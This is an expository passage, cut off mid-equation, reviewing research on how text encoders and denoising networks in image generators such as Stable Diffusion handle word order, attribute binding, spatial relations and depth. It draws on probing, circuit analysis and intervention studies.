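CLIP was the other common encoder of that period. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, measured how much of a caption's information is kept in the single vector that CLIP makes from it. They trained a language model on about three million web captions to reconstruct each caption from its vector, then tested it on 18,100 new prompts. Many of the prompts combined random nouns, as in "a crab lifting a rhino", so that the language model couldn't guess the wording. If a powerful language model can't recover a detail from the vector, an image model probably can't use that detail either.

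The decoder recovered 13.2% of the prompts word for word from a smaller CLIP model's vectors and 28.5% from a larger one's. For SBERT, a sentence encoder trained only on text, the figure was 41.6%. Kamath and colleagues trained a T5 encoder specifically so that sentences could be recovered from its vectors, and the figure was 92.9%, so a single vector can hold enough information to reconstruct most of the prompts. The table gives the percentage of exact reconstructions for some kinds of prompt.

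| Prompts like | Smaller CLIP | Larger CLIP | SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an orange cat" | 38.2 | 81.8 | 91.8 |
| "a cat and a dog" | 13.4 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| "an orange cat and a brown dog" | 17.8 | 23.6 | 32.8 |
| "a cat chasing a dog" | 6.6 | 37.2 | 48.8 |
| "a cat to the left of a dog" | 6.2 | 17.8 | 44.8 |

Exact reconstruction is a strict test. The smaller CLIP model scored only 3% on prompts as simple as "a cat", partly because the decoder invented details, turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand". Such an error doesn't show that CLIP can't represent a tarantula. The larger model's drop from 48.4% to 17.8% when "to the left of" replaces "and" is more informative, because both prompts contain two animals but their order matters only with "to the left of".

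The test also examines a single vector that represents the whole caption. Kamath and colleagues list DALL-E 2 among the models that rely on this kind of encoder, which is consistent with how often it draws all the right objects in the wrong relations. Stable Diffusion's cross-attention receives a separate vector for each word-piece, and together these vectors may preserve more information.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, found that CLIP's vectors contain information about which colour belongs to which object, though CLIP makes little use of it when matching captions to pictures. They used pictures and captions of simple coloured shapes. When CLIP had to choose between the right caption for a picture and the same caption with the colours swapped, it was right 58% of the time, little better than guessing. They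 then trained linear probes to read the colour of a particular object, such as the cube, from CLIP's vectors. The probes picked the right colour out of eight 96% of the time for pictures and 100% for captions, on pairings of colour and shape that were not in their training data.

So each half of CLIP represents which colour goes with which object, but the two halves represent it differently, and comparing their vectors directly doesn't bring it out. A single matrix $A$ nearly fixed this. CLIP scores an image $x$ against a caption $y$ by the inner product of their vectors, and Koishigarina and colleagues replaced this score with

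$$\big\langle f_{\text{image}}(x),\; A\,f_{\text{text}}(y)\big\rangle$$

Training only $A$, with word-swapped captions as wrong answers, raised accuracy from 58% to 95%. Multiplying a vector by a matrix can't add information about the caption, so the information must have been there already. Ordinary CLIP training put little pressure on the model to align its two halves in this way, since its batches rarely contain swapped captions.

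The probes' 100% accuracy on captions is weaker evidence than it sounds. As a check, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders that only had to register which attributes were present, and probes still recovered the right colour from these encoders' text vectors 85% of the time. The figure for images was 66%, so the image evidence is stronger. They also concentrated on attributes, so their probes don't show that CLIP's vectors keep the numbers, negations and spatial relations that Kamath and colleagues often couldn't recover.

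The two studies are compatible. Choosing one of eight colours for a known object in a caption of known form is far easier than writing out an unknown caption word for word. Information can be present even when only a specialised decoder can recover it.

A denoising network could be such a specialised reader. It doesn't use CLIP's matching score. Its cross-attention first multiplies the text vectors by learned matrices to make keys and values, and these matrices could do the job of $A$. Whether they learn to do so depends on how much it lowers the training loss.

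CLIP's design also limits what information each word's vector can hold. As *TIE* (2026) describes, each word-piece in CLIP's text encoder takes information only from itself and earlier ones. In "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere", the vector for "cube" may include red, but not the relation or the sphere. Only the vectors from "sphere" onward can combine all of these. In T5, each vector can draw on the whole sentence.

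### Drawing from an unfinished encoding

A text encoder works in layers, each of which revises the vectors from the one before. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, took the vectors from intermediate layers and had the denoising network draw from them. If $h^{l}$ stands for the vectors after layer $l$, the picture is

$$I_l=\mathrm{Diff}\big(\mathrm{norm}(h^{l})\big)$$

where $\mathrm{norm}$ is the rescaling that the encoder normally applies to its last layer and $\mathrm{Diff}$ is the rest of the generator. They did this for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a CLIP-type encoder, and for Deep Floyd, an open model patterned on Imagen with a T5 encoder. People and GPT-4V then answered questions about what the pictures showed.

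In Deep Floyd, single objects appeared between layers 4 and 16, objects in a requested colour between layers 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects only around layers 20 to 24. Earlier layers often gave the right elements in the wrong arrangement. For a cake on a cloud, layer 8 showed a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 showed clouds as frosting, and only the last layer showed the cake on the cloud.

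The denoising network was the same throughout, so the encoder's later layers must have contributed something that the network couldn't make up for by itself. They may have computed the relation or converted it into a form the network could use. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the network had trained only on vectors from the last layer. The main results also leave out prompts for which the finished encoding gave a wrong picture.

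Toker and colleagues found a difference between the two encoders that fits how the encoders were trained. One noun in a phrase often depends grammatically on another, as "tennis" depends on "player" in "a tennis player". With T5, the governing noun more often appeared at an earlier layer than the dependent one, whatever their order in the prompt. With CLIP, the noun that came first in the prompt tended to appear at an earlier layer, whatever its grammatical role. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there were only 40 prompts of each kind and the encoders differ in size and data as well as in training task.

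### Taking a small generator apart

Public image generators are too complicated for anyone to trace a sentence all the way through, so Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small ones from scratch. They made 10,000 images, each with two different shapes, one red and one blue, on a grey background. The captions, such as "red square is above and to the left of blue circle", described eight spatial relations in several wordings each, and some left out colour words.

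The denoising network was a transformer in which text enters only through cross-attention. Wang and colleagues kept its design fixed and changed the word vectors. One version used vectors from T5. Another gave each word-piece a random vector, the same each time it occurred, plus a code for its position in the sentence. This encoder contains no information about language, not even that "left" and "right" are related, so the denoising network has to do all the processing of the sentence. A further version dropped the position codes.

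With random vectors and position codes, the largest network got the relation right 84% of the time, slightly better than the 81% with T5, so this task doesn't require pretrained language knowledge. Without position codes, the figure fell to 21%, almost exactly what chance would give. That network drew the right shapes in 86% of its images. If it matched colours to shapes at random, it should bind them correctly in half of these, or 43%, and the measured figure was 41.5%. If it also chose at random which object to treat as first in the caption, it should get the relation right in half of those again, or 21.5%.

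Wang and colleagues then looked for the mechanism in the network with random vectors and position codes. Each cross-attention layer runs several copies of the attention calculation in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. One head in one layer stood out because it linked the first-named object to the relation word. For an image cell with position code $E_{\text{pos}}$ and a relation word with vector $V_{\text{rel}}$, its score is essentially

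$$\big(W_q E_{\text{pos}}\big)^{T}\big(W_k V_{\text{rel}}\big)$$

where $W_q$ and $W_k$ are the head's learned matrices for queries and keys. For "above", this score is highest at the top of the canvas and falls off smoothly towards the bottom. For "below and to the right", the map is the sum of the maps for "below" and "right". The head is active from the very first denoising step, when the image is still pure noise, so it can mark where the first object should go before there is any picture.

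A head in a later layer links each object's region to the word for its shape and is most active a few steps afterwards. To test whether this head depends on the marks, Wang and colleagues fed it only position codes and the relation head's output. The marked cells then attended to "square", but they showed no clear pattern when the relation head's output was removed.

Removing the relation head's access to the relation word cut relation accuracy from 67% to 33%, and removing any other head made almost no difference. (The intact network scored 67% in this test, lower than its 84% in the main evaluation.) Removing the shape head's access to the shape words cut shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Neither head is solely responsible for its task, since 33% is well above the 12.5% expected from choosing randomly among eight relations.

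By the structural standard, this is about as clear a case of understanding as there could be. One internal state corresponds to the relation, another to the identity of the object, and interfering with one leaves the other mostly intact. The denoising network developed both states without help from the encoder.

### The same task with T5

With T5, the denoising network got the relation between the shapes in a different way. Wang and colleagues hid individual words from the image cells and found that hiding the relation word made little difference. Hiding the second shape word, such as "circle" in "red square is above blue circle", lowered accuracy by 50% for shapes, for matching colours to shapes, and for relations. T5 had already mixed the relation into the vector for "circle", and the denoising network was getting it from there.

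Hiding a word removes everything its vector contains, so this result alone doesn't isolate the relation. Wang and colleagues therefore split the vector for the second shape word into a sum:

$$V^{*}_{\text{shape2}} \approx V_{\text{shape2}}+V_{\text{colour2}}+V_{\text{shape1}}+V_{\text{rel}}$$

The denoising network had learned to amplify the relation. The relation accounted for about 12% of the variation in T5's vectors and about 21% after the network's first processing step, while the shape's share fell from 37.5% to 15%.

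They then edited the vector for "square" in a prompt that put a blue circle to the lower left of a red square, subtracting the component for "lower left" and adding three times the component for "lower right". The circle moved to the other side, and the shapes and colours stayed the same. This intervention on the sentence's meaning had the predicted effect. The factor of three calls for some caution, since an ordinary prompt wouldn't produce such a strong signal.

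The T5 version was less reliable when the wording of the prompt changed slightly. The table gives the share of images with the right relation for prompts in the same form as the training captions and for prompts with "the" added before the second object.

| Word vectors | Training form | With "the" added |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with position codes | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Random, without position codes | 0.21 | 0.21 |
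| T5 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| CLIP | 0.76 | 0.78 |

When "the" was added, the T5 network still drew the right shapes in the right colours. But the extra word shifts T5's vector for the second shape word, partly along the directions that represent relations involving "left". In images 128 pixels wide, the first object was on average 34 pixels to the left of the second, although the requested directions should have cancelled out. Inverting the sentence or replacing a colour word with a synonym also made the results much worse.

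Wang and colleagues attribute the fragility to reading the relation and the object from one vector. But their CLIP version also depends mainly on the second shape word and hardly at all on the relation word, and adding "the" did not harm it. Part of the cause must therefore be specific to T5's vectors or to how the network learned to use them.

With random vectors, a network can't connect "red" with "crimson" if "crimson" never occurred in training, a drawback the table doesn't show. Pretrained encoders give related words similar vectors, which matters much more for prompts from the public than for captions with three shapes and two colours.

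### From coloured shapes to real prompts

A toy task can prove that a denoising network is able to learn to use word order by itself, and that the same network can rely on a pretrained encoder for this when it has one. The task can't show how often either happens in a generator trained on the web.

The task also uses simple language. Every training caption names one object, then a relation, then the other object, so a word's position almost determines its role. A network can succeed without the kind of grammar needed to understand "the dog that the cat chased". The relations are all directions on a flat canvas, so a smooth map can express them, but no such map exists for "chasing" or "helping".

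Wang and colleagues also tried their methods on PixArt-Sigma, a public model with a similar design, and got weaker results. The model's accuracy was above the trivial level for only 8 of 30 pairs of objects. They ran the word-hiding test on its most successful prompt, about a dog on the left of a human. Most of the spatial information was in the relation word, with some in the nouns. In the T5 toy network, the relation word had hardly mattered. They also found three heads whose scores form the expected kind of spatial map. The finding about heads therefore seems to apply to a real model better than the finding about where the relation is stored, though one prompt is weak evidence for either.

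### Missing or misaligned?

Wang and colleagues conclude that improving text encoders may help models depict spatial relations more than improving denoising networks would. Hemmat, Vali Sanian and colleagues diagnose the problem differently in *ORCA* (2026). Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux added a T5 encoder beside CLIP to preserve sentence structure, but such models still put attributes on the wrong objects. Hemmat and colleagues argue that sentence structure reaches the denoising network in a form shaped by language modelling, and that the ordinary training loss does not directly reward the network for matching that structure to visual structure.

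ORCA adds a second training loss, which pushes part of the denoising network's internal state towards the features that DINOv2, a vision network trained on images without captions, computes for the clean picture. The difference between the prompt's T5 and CLIP vectors determines which part is pushed. Hemmat and colleagues chose this difference because it should reflect the sentence structure that T5 keeps and CLIP loses. ORCA does not change the procedure for generating images.

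The networks were trained on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and compared after 150,000 steps. On the GenEval benchmark, success at placing objects rose from 2.5% to 7.3%, and success at giving two objects the right colours rose from 2.3% to 6.8%. An older method that matches DINOv2's features in the same way for every prompt reached 5.0% on placement and 3.0% on colours.

These figures fit the diagnosis but don't establish it. Even with ORCA, the network failed on more than nine in ten prompts of each kind. Hemmat and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and they infer misalignment from the improvement without measuring it in the main experiments. Their test of whether the difference between T5 and CLIP matters used a measure of image quality, so part of the gain could come from better visual features in general.

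Ordinary training can be enough to teach a network which direction in T5's vectors corresponds to which direction on the canvas. The T5 version of the toy network learned this with only the usual loss, but its captions always stated the relation, and it had almost nothing else to learn. When captions mention position only occasionally, the same loss gives a much weaker signal. On this view, the misalignment comes from the captions as much as from T5, which would help explain why training on detailed machine-written captions improved DALL-E 3.

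Wu and Summa (2026), in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, come at the problem from the repair side. They measured how far the encoder's vector $h$ for a phrase like "a blue pizza" is from the prediction $\hat h$ of a simple model that combines the vectors for "blue", "pizza" and the rest of the prompt:

$$R=\frac{\|h-\hat h\|}{\|h\|}$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A score based on this quantity perfectly separated 216 unusual prompts from 216 ordinary ones, though word frequency alone did fairly well. Among the unusual prompts, the score also predicted, before any denoising had begun, which ones would come out with the wrong attribute.

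If bad vectors caused the failures, repairing the vectors should help. Wu and Summa trained small add-on networks to make the vectors of unusual prompts more like those of ordinary ones. The vectors did become more alike, but a smaller share of each object's area had the right colour. Strengthening the attribute word in the denoising network's cross-attention raised that share by 2.7 percentage points. This comparison used only six prompts, so the size of the effect is unreliable.

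Wu and Summa note that changing the vectors can work, as it did in an earlier method, WiCLP, which optimised them for the denoising network. This fits the idea that a good vector is one that a particular denoising network can use, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that some vectors are simply better descriptions of the sentence.

### Language models as encoders

In newer designs, the boundary between the encoder and the denoising network is less clear. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes one such design, Qwen-Image, in which text and image vectors have separate weights but share an attention calculation. The text vectors therefore keep changing inside the denoising network. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds that the first block in a network of the same family works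 mainly on the text. Slightly disturbing that block's text processing left the pictures plausible but no longer faithful to the prompt, so the denoising network evidently processes some of the prompt's meaning itself.

Later layers may lose some of the information in the text input. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) tracked which word vectors lie close to one another in these networks and found that the groupings in the input gradually disappear. The text vectors also move closer together, which may make fine details of the prompt harder to recover.

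The other change is the use of large language models as encoders. *SeFi-Image* (2026) takes its text vectors from Qwen3-VL, a language model that also accepts images, and joins the vectors from several layers, as the image generator FLUX.2 does. If early layers represent separate concepts and later ones their combination, as Diffusion Lens suggests for T5, this gives the denoising network access to both. The developers chose a language model for its grasp of long prompts, counting and spatial relations, but this explains their choice and is not a measured comparison.

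A better encoder doesn't guarantee that the picture will match the prompt. *CCG Diffusion* gives examples from Sana, a diffusion transformer with a language model as its encoder. When prompted for a blue banana and a green vase, Sana drew a yellow banana and a blue vase. When prompted for a chicken on the right of a suitcase, it put the chicken on top. The language model could very likely have answered "what colour is the banana?" about the first prompt. If so, the information was either lost between the encoder's vectors and the picture or never in a form that the denoising network could use.

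### Language models as rewriters

A language model can also help by changing the prompt before the encoder receives it. CCG Diffusion uses a grammatical analysis instead of a language model to rewrite an ambiguous sentence so that only the intended reading remains. It also steers cross-attention so that each attribute stays with its object. On both Stable Diffusion and Sana, the combination did better than the other methods tested at binding attributes and at two-dimensional spatial relations. Both generators could therefore draw more of these scenes correctly than they did from the plain prompt.

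When a rewriter edits the prompt first, a correct picture is evidence only that the image generator can handle the language left in the rewritten prompt. Rewriting "not a sheep" as "an empty meadow" removes the negation, so the picture is no evidence that the later parts of the system can handle "not". If the rewriter turns "a horse riding an astronaut" into "an astronaut on hands and knees with a small horse sitting on his back", the denoising network gets a more explicit sentence, but it still has to follow the sentence's structure to put the horse on the astronaut's back rather than the reverse.

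Some systems go further and have a language model assign each object a region of the image and a short prompt. The image network then needs to draw only one object in each region. It must still make the objects fit together in scale, lighting and overlap, so these systems test whether the network can represent a scene, but test very little of its understanding of language.

### Crediting a part or the whole

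One response is the component view, which attributes understanding to whichever part of the system interprets the sentence. On this view, the denoising network understands the relations in the version with random vectors, since nothing else there could, while T5 does much of the understanding in the version with T5. In a product that reasons about the request before drawing, the language model does most of it. An advantage of this view is that experiments can test it by changing one part and keeping the rest.

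Some abilities can't be assigned to one part of the system because they exist only in the connection between parts. In the T5 version, the encoder supplies a direction that distinguishes "left of" from "right of" in text. The matrices $W_q$ and $W_k$, which are in the denoising network and not in T5, link that direction to a side of the canvas, but they can't do this without T5's vector. Similarly, when $P=e\,d$, we can't say how much of the success is due to $e$, because $e$ is multiplied by $d$.

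On the whole-system view, then, the credit for following the sentence belongs to the combination, much as some of Searle's critics said that the room understands Chinese although the man in it doesn't. This suits the compositional standard, which depends only on whether the output is right. It is less helpful for the argument about diffusion models, because the diffusion model may contribute little to the system's success. Once a language model is added to assign every object its place, the whole system may follow sentences very well while its image network does little more than a renderer does with a file of coordinates.

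The grounding standard provides the strongest argument for the whole-system view. T5 is trained on text without images, while a denoising network is trained on images but depends on T5 to work out what the sentence says when it gets its relations from T5. If the system's "left of" refers to anything spatial, it does so because training connected the two networks.

To find out what diffusion training contributes by itself, researchers could repeat the comparison between random vectors and T5 on real photographs, with prompts that reverse who does what. If the version with random vectors used word order, that ability would have to come from the denoising network. The comparison would take a lot of compute, because every encoder needs its own full training run, and the version with random vectors would have to learn the meaning of every word from captions alone.

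## Depth, objects and geometry inside the denoising network

The small network that put a red square above a blue circle drew on a flat grey canvas, where neither shape could hide the other. A picture of a dog in front of a bicycle also has to show depth. A generator could get the depth right by reproducing patterns from the many pictures of dogs and bicycles in its training data, or it could represent how far away each part of the scene is and draw the picture accordingly.

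Chen and colleagues looked for such a representation in Stable Diffusion v1.4, first with linear probes and then with interventions.

### Training the probes

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 images, each from a different prompt and different starting noise. The scenes don't exist, so their depth can't be measured, and two other networks provided the labels for training the probes. TRACER, a detection model, marked the most eye-catching object in each image. MiDaS, a depth estimator, gave each pixel a value for how near it looks. The researchers then discarded sexual and violent images, the roughly 10% that were visibly distorted, images without depth (such as black-and-white comic art), and images in which TRACER found no object. That left 617 images for training and testing the probes.

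Let $h_i$ be the activations of a self-attention layer at cell $i$ of the image grid. The depth probe predicts

$$\hat d_i = w\cdot h_i$$

with the same weights $w$ for every cell. Many of the layers use a grid of 16 by 16 cells with 1,280 activations each, so a depth probe for one of them has only 1,280 weights. The object probe has twice as many, because it computes one score for "object" and one for "background". The program then stretches the small grid of predictions to the size of the image.

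The probe processes one cell at a time, so it can't trace an outline or compare a cell with its neighbours. If its predictions show where the chair ends and the wall begins, the network has already put that information into each cell.

Chen and colleagues scored the object probe with the Dice coefficient, which measures how well two regions overlap. For a predicted region $A$ and TRACER's region $B$, it is

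$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

A score of 1 means the regions are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. If both regions contain 100 pixels and share 85 of them, the score is 0.85.

For depth, they used the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat d_i-d_i\big)^2}$$

where $d_i$ is MiDaS's value for pixel $i$ and $N$ is the number of pixels. It is a typical size for the error, with large errors counting extra. The values have no physical unit here, so an RMSE means little without something to compare it with.

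| Activations that the probe reads | Denoising step | Object overlap (Dice, higher is better) | Depth error (RMSE, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 5 of 15 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoising network | 15 of 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Same network with random weights | 15 of 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 5 of 15 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder | 15 of 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Training the network cut the depth error in half, from 0.95 to 0.47, and nearly tripled the object overlap, from 0.30 to 0.85. This comparison favors the random network, because its scores are the best that any probe got, while the trained network's are averages. The depth result also doesn't depend on a single layer, since the error ranges from 0.47 to 0.59 among the six layers for which Chen and colleagues give separate figures.

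The autoencoder, an encoder and decoder pair, converts between pixels and the latent. Once the image is finished, a probe can find the main object fairly well from the autoencoder's activations, perhaps because the object differs from its background in colour or sharpness. Depth is much harder to read from these activations, so the denoising network must compute depth, or at least make it much more explicit than it is in the latent. Depth is therefore better evidence of a scene representation than the object mask, which only marks the part of a flat picture that stands out.

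Chen and colleagues also probed the convolutional layers, which gave weaker results. The results improved only where the grid was so coarse that a layer's small window covered much of the picture. Information about depth is therefore strongest in the self-attention layers, which Kamb and Ganguli's mosaic theory does not yet explain.

### Depth in what looks like noise

The probes reached nearly their highest accuracy by step 5, when a person looking at the partly denoised image sees hardly anything but noise. In one example, the object probe found the object's outline at step 2. TRACER could not find the objects in these noisy images. MiDaS did not detect the layout of a hotel room until step 11, but the depth probe had found it by step 5.

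The comparison doesn't quite support the conclusion that the network represents a scene in three dimensions before forming a picture of it. TRACER and MiDaS received the noisy image, whereas the denoising network's prediction of the noise amounts to a guess at the clean one. Early in the process, this guess is blurry, but it can still show a bed on the left and a window behind it. A fairer test would give MiDaS this guess, converted to pixels. If MiDaS could find the room's depth there too, depth would have appeared in the network together with a rough picture rather than before it.

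Either way, the network sets the layout early. This fits what Wang and colleagues saw in their small generator, where the attention head that placed the first object was active from the first step.

### Moving an object from inside

For the interventions, Chen and colleagues shifted the mask of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels both sideways and vertically, in an image 512 pixels wide. Then they kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations $h$ in small steps, roughly

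$$h \leftarrow h-\eta\,\nabla_h\,\mathcal{L}\big(p(h),\,d'\big)$$

where $p(h)$ is the probe's prediction, $d'$ the shifted mask, $\mathcal{L}$ the error between them and $\eta$ a step size.

The researchers intervened during the first five denoising steps, with five different shifts for each of the 371 test images. TRACER then marked the object in the new picture, and the marked region had a median overlap of 0.69 with the shifted mask. Without intervention, the overlap between the shifted mask and the object's original position was 0.46.

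The second figure can be this high for an object that hasn't moved because many of these objects fill much of the picture. A square 325 pixels wide still overlaps with its old position by about 46% after a shift of 105 pixels in both directions. Going from 0.46 to 0.69 closes about 43% of the gap to a perfect match. The intervention therefore has a clear effect but falls far short of complete control. This is not surprising, since the starting noise is unchanged and may still make the old position more likely.

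For depth, they shifted the whole depth map and altered all the self-attention layers during the first three steps. The median error between the shifted map and the picture's depth was 0.63 for the new picture and 1.02 for the original.

A probe reads the object's position from the activations as well at the last step as at any other, but changing the activations late in the process no longer moves the object effectively. The position is still in the activations, but the network has stopped using it to place the object, which probes alone would not have shown.

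The changes probably did more than disrupt the network. Random damage might move an object, but we would not expect it to move the object up and to the left for one target and down and to the right for another. The scores measure only where the object is and how deep the scene looks, so a picture with a different dog in the right place would score just as well as one with the same dog.

Chen and colleagues also tried adding an object. They copied the main object's part of the depth map, pasted it beside the original and moved the copy further back. A second object appeared in that place, and it looked more distant as they increased its depth. In one example it also became smaller, as perspective requires. But they had already shrunk the copy in the depth map, so the network may only have filled the shape it was given. They edited these maps by hand and report examples instead of a success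 rate.

These experiments are good evidence that Stable Diffusion has a world model under the static definition. But a match of 0.69 suggests that the internal variable is only one of several influences on the output.

### How far to trust the labels

The depth labels came from MiDaS, so a probe that matches them has learned to predict MiDaS's estimates rather than actual depth. If MiDaS labels blurry regions as distant, a network that represents blur would seem to represent depth. Judging the interventions with TRACER and MiDaS again doesn't remove this problem.

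Depth sensors do remove it. El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 photographs of real rooms for which a Microsoft Kinect had recorded the distance to each point. They added a trace of noise to each photograph, ran the network once with an empty prompt, and trained a probe on its activations. The probe's error was 0.48 metres, and for 83% of the pixels its estimate was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. (The resemblance to Chen and colleagues' 0.47 is a coincidence, because theirs isn't in metres.)

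This nonlinear probe combined several layers and neighbouring cells, so it could have computed some of the depth itself. But the same kind of probe had an error of 0.95 metres with CLIP, and its depth maps did little more than mark the floor as near, so most of the difference must come from the networks. A large version of DINOv2 had the lowest error, 0.31 metres. DINOv2 is a vision network that does not generate images, so a network can learn to represent depth without learning to generate them.

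The choice of images is a harder problem. Chen and colleagues removed 38% of the images Stable Diffusion generated, including the distorted ones. Excluding those was reasonable, since MiDaS can't give a sensible depth map for a body with its parts in the wrong places. But these are the cases where the network's internal layout would be most useful to examine, because the distortion might come from a muddled layout or from a sound one that the later steps failed to carry out. The findings about depth therefore apply only to images that turned out reasonably well.

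MiDaS estimates relative depth. Its output is proportional to $1/D$, where $D$ is the distance from the camera, but it doesn't fix the overall scale, so a street of full-sized houses and a perfect model of it on a table can have the same depth labels. The probes therefore show that the network represents which things are nearer, and by roughly what ratio, but they don't show that it represents absolute sizes, such as a car being four metres long.

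### Shadows, supports and hidden parts

In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested seven properties of a scene, using real photographs with existing annotations. For each property, they trained a linear classifier to answer a yes-or-no question about two marked regions, such as whether the table supports the paper. The classifier received only the difference between the network's average activations in the two regions.

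They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random pair of regions for which the answer is yes than to a random pair for which it is no. Guessing gets 50% and a perfect classifier gets 100%. VQGAN, in the last column, is an older image generator.

| Question about regions A and B | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP | VQGAN |
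|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A further away than B? | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 91.8 |
| Are they on the same flat surface? | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 81.3 |
| Is one the shadow of the other? | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 89.0 |
| Does B support A? | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 84.1 |
| Are they on perpendicular surfaces? | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| Are they parts of one object, split by something in front? | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 78.4 |
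| Are they made of the same material? | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 65.5 |

Some of the highest scores may reflect easy questions. OpenCLIP gets 99.2 for depth, though El Banani and colleagues found that smaller CLIP models of a similar type produce very poor depth maps. Zhan and colleagues' depth test is much easier than producing a map. They used only pairs in which one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other, and in a photograph of a room, knowing which region is the floor and which is the far wall is often enough to tell which is farther away. The shadow test is probably easy for a similar reason, because a shadow usually lies right beside its object.

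Perpendicular surfaces are a better test, because a tabletop and a wall can be anywhere in the picture and their materials are little help in judging the angle between them. Stable Diffusion scores 86.0 on this test, well ahead of OpenCLIP and slightly ahead of DINOv2. This suggests that its activations contain the orientation of surfaces as well as their distance. El Banani and colleagues found similar evidence in rooms, where their probes estimated surface orientation to within 11.25 degrees for 58% of pixels from Stable Diffusion and 29% from CLIP.

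The weak result for hidden objects matters more for the argument that following a prompt requires representing the scene. A network that draws a dog partly hiding a bicycle's front wheel should represent the two visible pieces as one wheel. Zhan and colleagues tested almost exactly this, using examples such as a partly hidden sofa, and Stable Diffusion scored only about six points higher than VQGAN. They note that a linear classifier may be too simple to find the information. Dedicated segmentation models also struggle with this task, so the difficulty isn't specific to generators.

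Zhan and colleagues' tests also differ from Chen and colleagues' in that they gave the network a finished photograph with some noise added. Scores were highest at low noise levels, so they measure what the network can extract from a nearly clear picture. Zhan and colleagues ran no interventions, so we don't know whether Stable Diffusion uses its information about supports or shadows when it generates images.

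They also used an empty prompt, as El Banani and colleagues did, so both studies are evidence about the network's model of scenes, not its understanding of language. Even when Chen and colleagues intervened to change the layout, they kept the prompt the same.

### One viewpoint or three dimensions?

A depth map contains a good deal of three-dimensional information. If the camera's focal length $f$ is known, a pixel at position $(u,v)$ from the centre of the image, with depth $D$, corresponds to the point

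$$(X,Y,Z)=\left(\frac{uD}{f},\ \frac{vD}{f},\ D\right)$$

Doing this for every pixel gives the visible surface of the scene but nothing behind it. A house and a painted film set of a house can have the same depth map, even though only the house has rooms behind its front wall. Researchers often call this kind of representation 2.5D.

To test whether networks have more than this, El Banani and colleagues used photographs of the same object taken from different directions. Without using a probe, they took a point in one photograph and looked for the point in the other with the most similar activations. If the network represents the object itself, the tip of a toy dinosaur's tail should have similar activations from any side. The table shows the percentage of matches that were close enough to the correct point on the object, using one group of layers for each network.

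| Difference in viewpoint | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 91.2 | 90.6 |
| 30–60° | 58.9 | 69.3 |
| 60–90° | 25.7 | 45.9 |
| 90–120° | 11.1 | 32.0 |

Stable Diffusion went from one of the best networks in the study to one of the worst, and its mistakes with chairs suggest why. When the viewpoint changed a lot, it confused one leg with another and one corner of the seat with another, but rarely a leg with a corner. The activations seem to represent something like "the chair leg on the right", which is a different leg when the camera moves to the other side.

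El Banani and colleagues conclude that the networks are "view-consistent, not 3D consistent". They suspect a link to a fault that others had noticed when using image diffusion models to build 3D objects. The objects sometimes had a face on both the front and the back, as if each side had been drawn separately. Ordinary training would not discourage this, because the network learns from one photograph at a time and never has to draw the same object from two angles.

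However, the matching test can give a low score to a network that represents depth well, because depth depends on the viewpoint. A point on a chair may be two metres from one camera and four metres from another, so a network that represented its distance perfectly would have to give it different activations in the two photographs, which would lower its score. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) found evidence of this problem. DINOv2 matched points across views very well but did much worse when probes had to recover the scene's 3D properties. Diffusion models matched points less well than other networks with similar accuracy on those probes. A poor matching score may therefore underestimate what a diffusion model represents about space.

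In another of El Banani and colleagues' examples, matching also failed for a model eagle when one photograph was merely rotated relative to the other. Rotating a photograph hides no part of the eagle and changes no distances, so a missing 3D model can't explain the failure. The activations therefore depend on which way up objects are.

A real understanding of shape may not have to be independent of viewpoint. El Banani and colleagues mention a theory of human vision by Jan Koenderink and Andrea van Doorn, in which people store a set of separate views and the connections between them. A network with such a set would fail the matching test unless the connections were also visible in its activations. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025), which adapts networks to process several views together, reports that error grew steadily with the difference in viewpoint for every network it used for comparison.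 So the decline is common among networks that process one image at a time.

This evidence suggests that Stable Diffusion has a model of the visible surface from the camera's position. It can use this model to determine which part of the bicycle the dog hides, but may not be able to draw the same dog and bicycle from behind.

### Shadows and vanishing points

A network could represent the visible surface and still draw it badly. Perspective is a good test of this, because it imposes exact conditions on parts of a picture that are far apart. Take an edge that starts at the point $P=(P_x,P_y,P_z)$ and runs in the direction $(d_x,d_y,d_z)$. After a distance $s$, its horizontal position in the picture is

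$$u(s)=f\,\frac{P_x+s\,d_x}{P_z+s\,d_z}\;\longrightarrow\; f\,\frac{d_x}{d_z}\quad\text{as } s\to\infty$$

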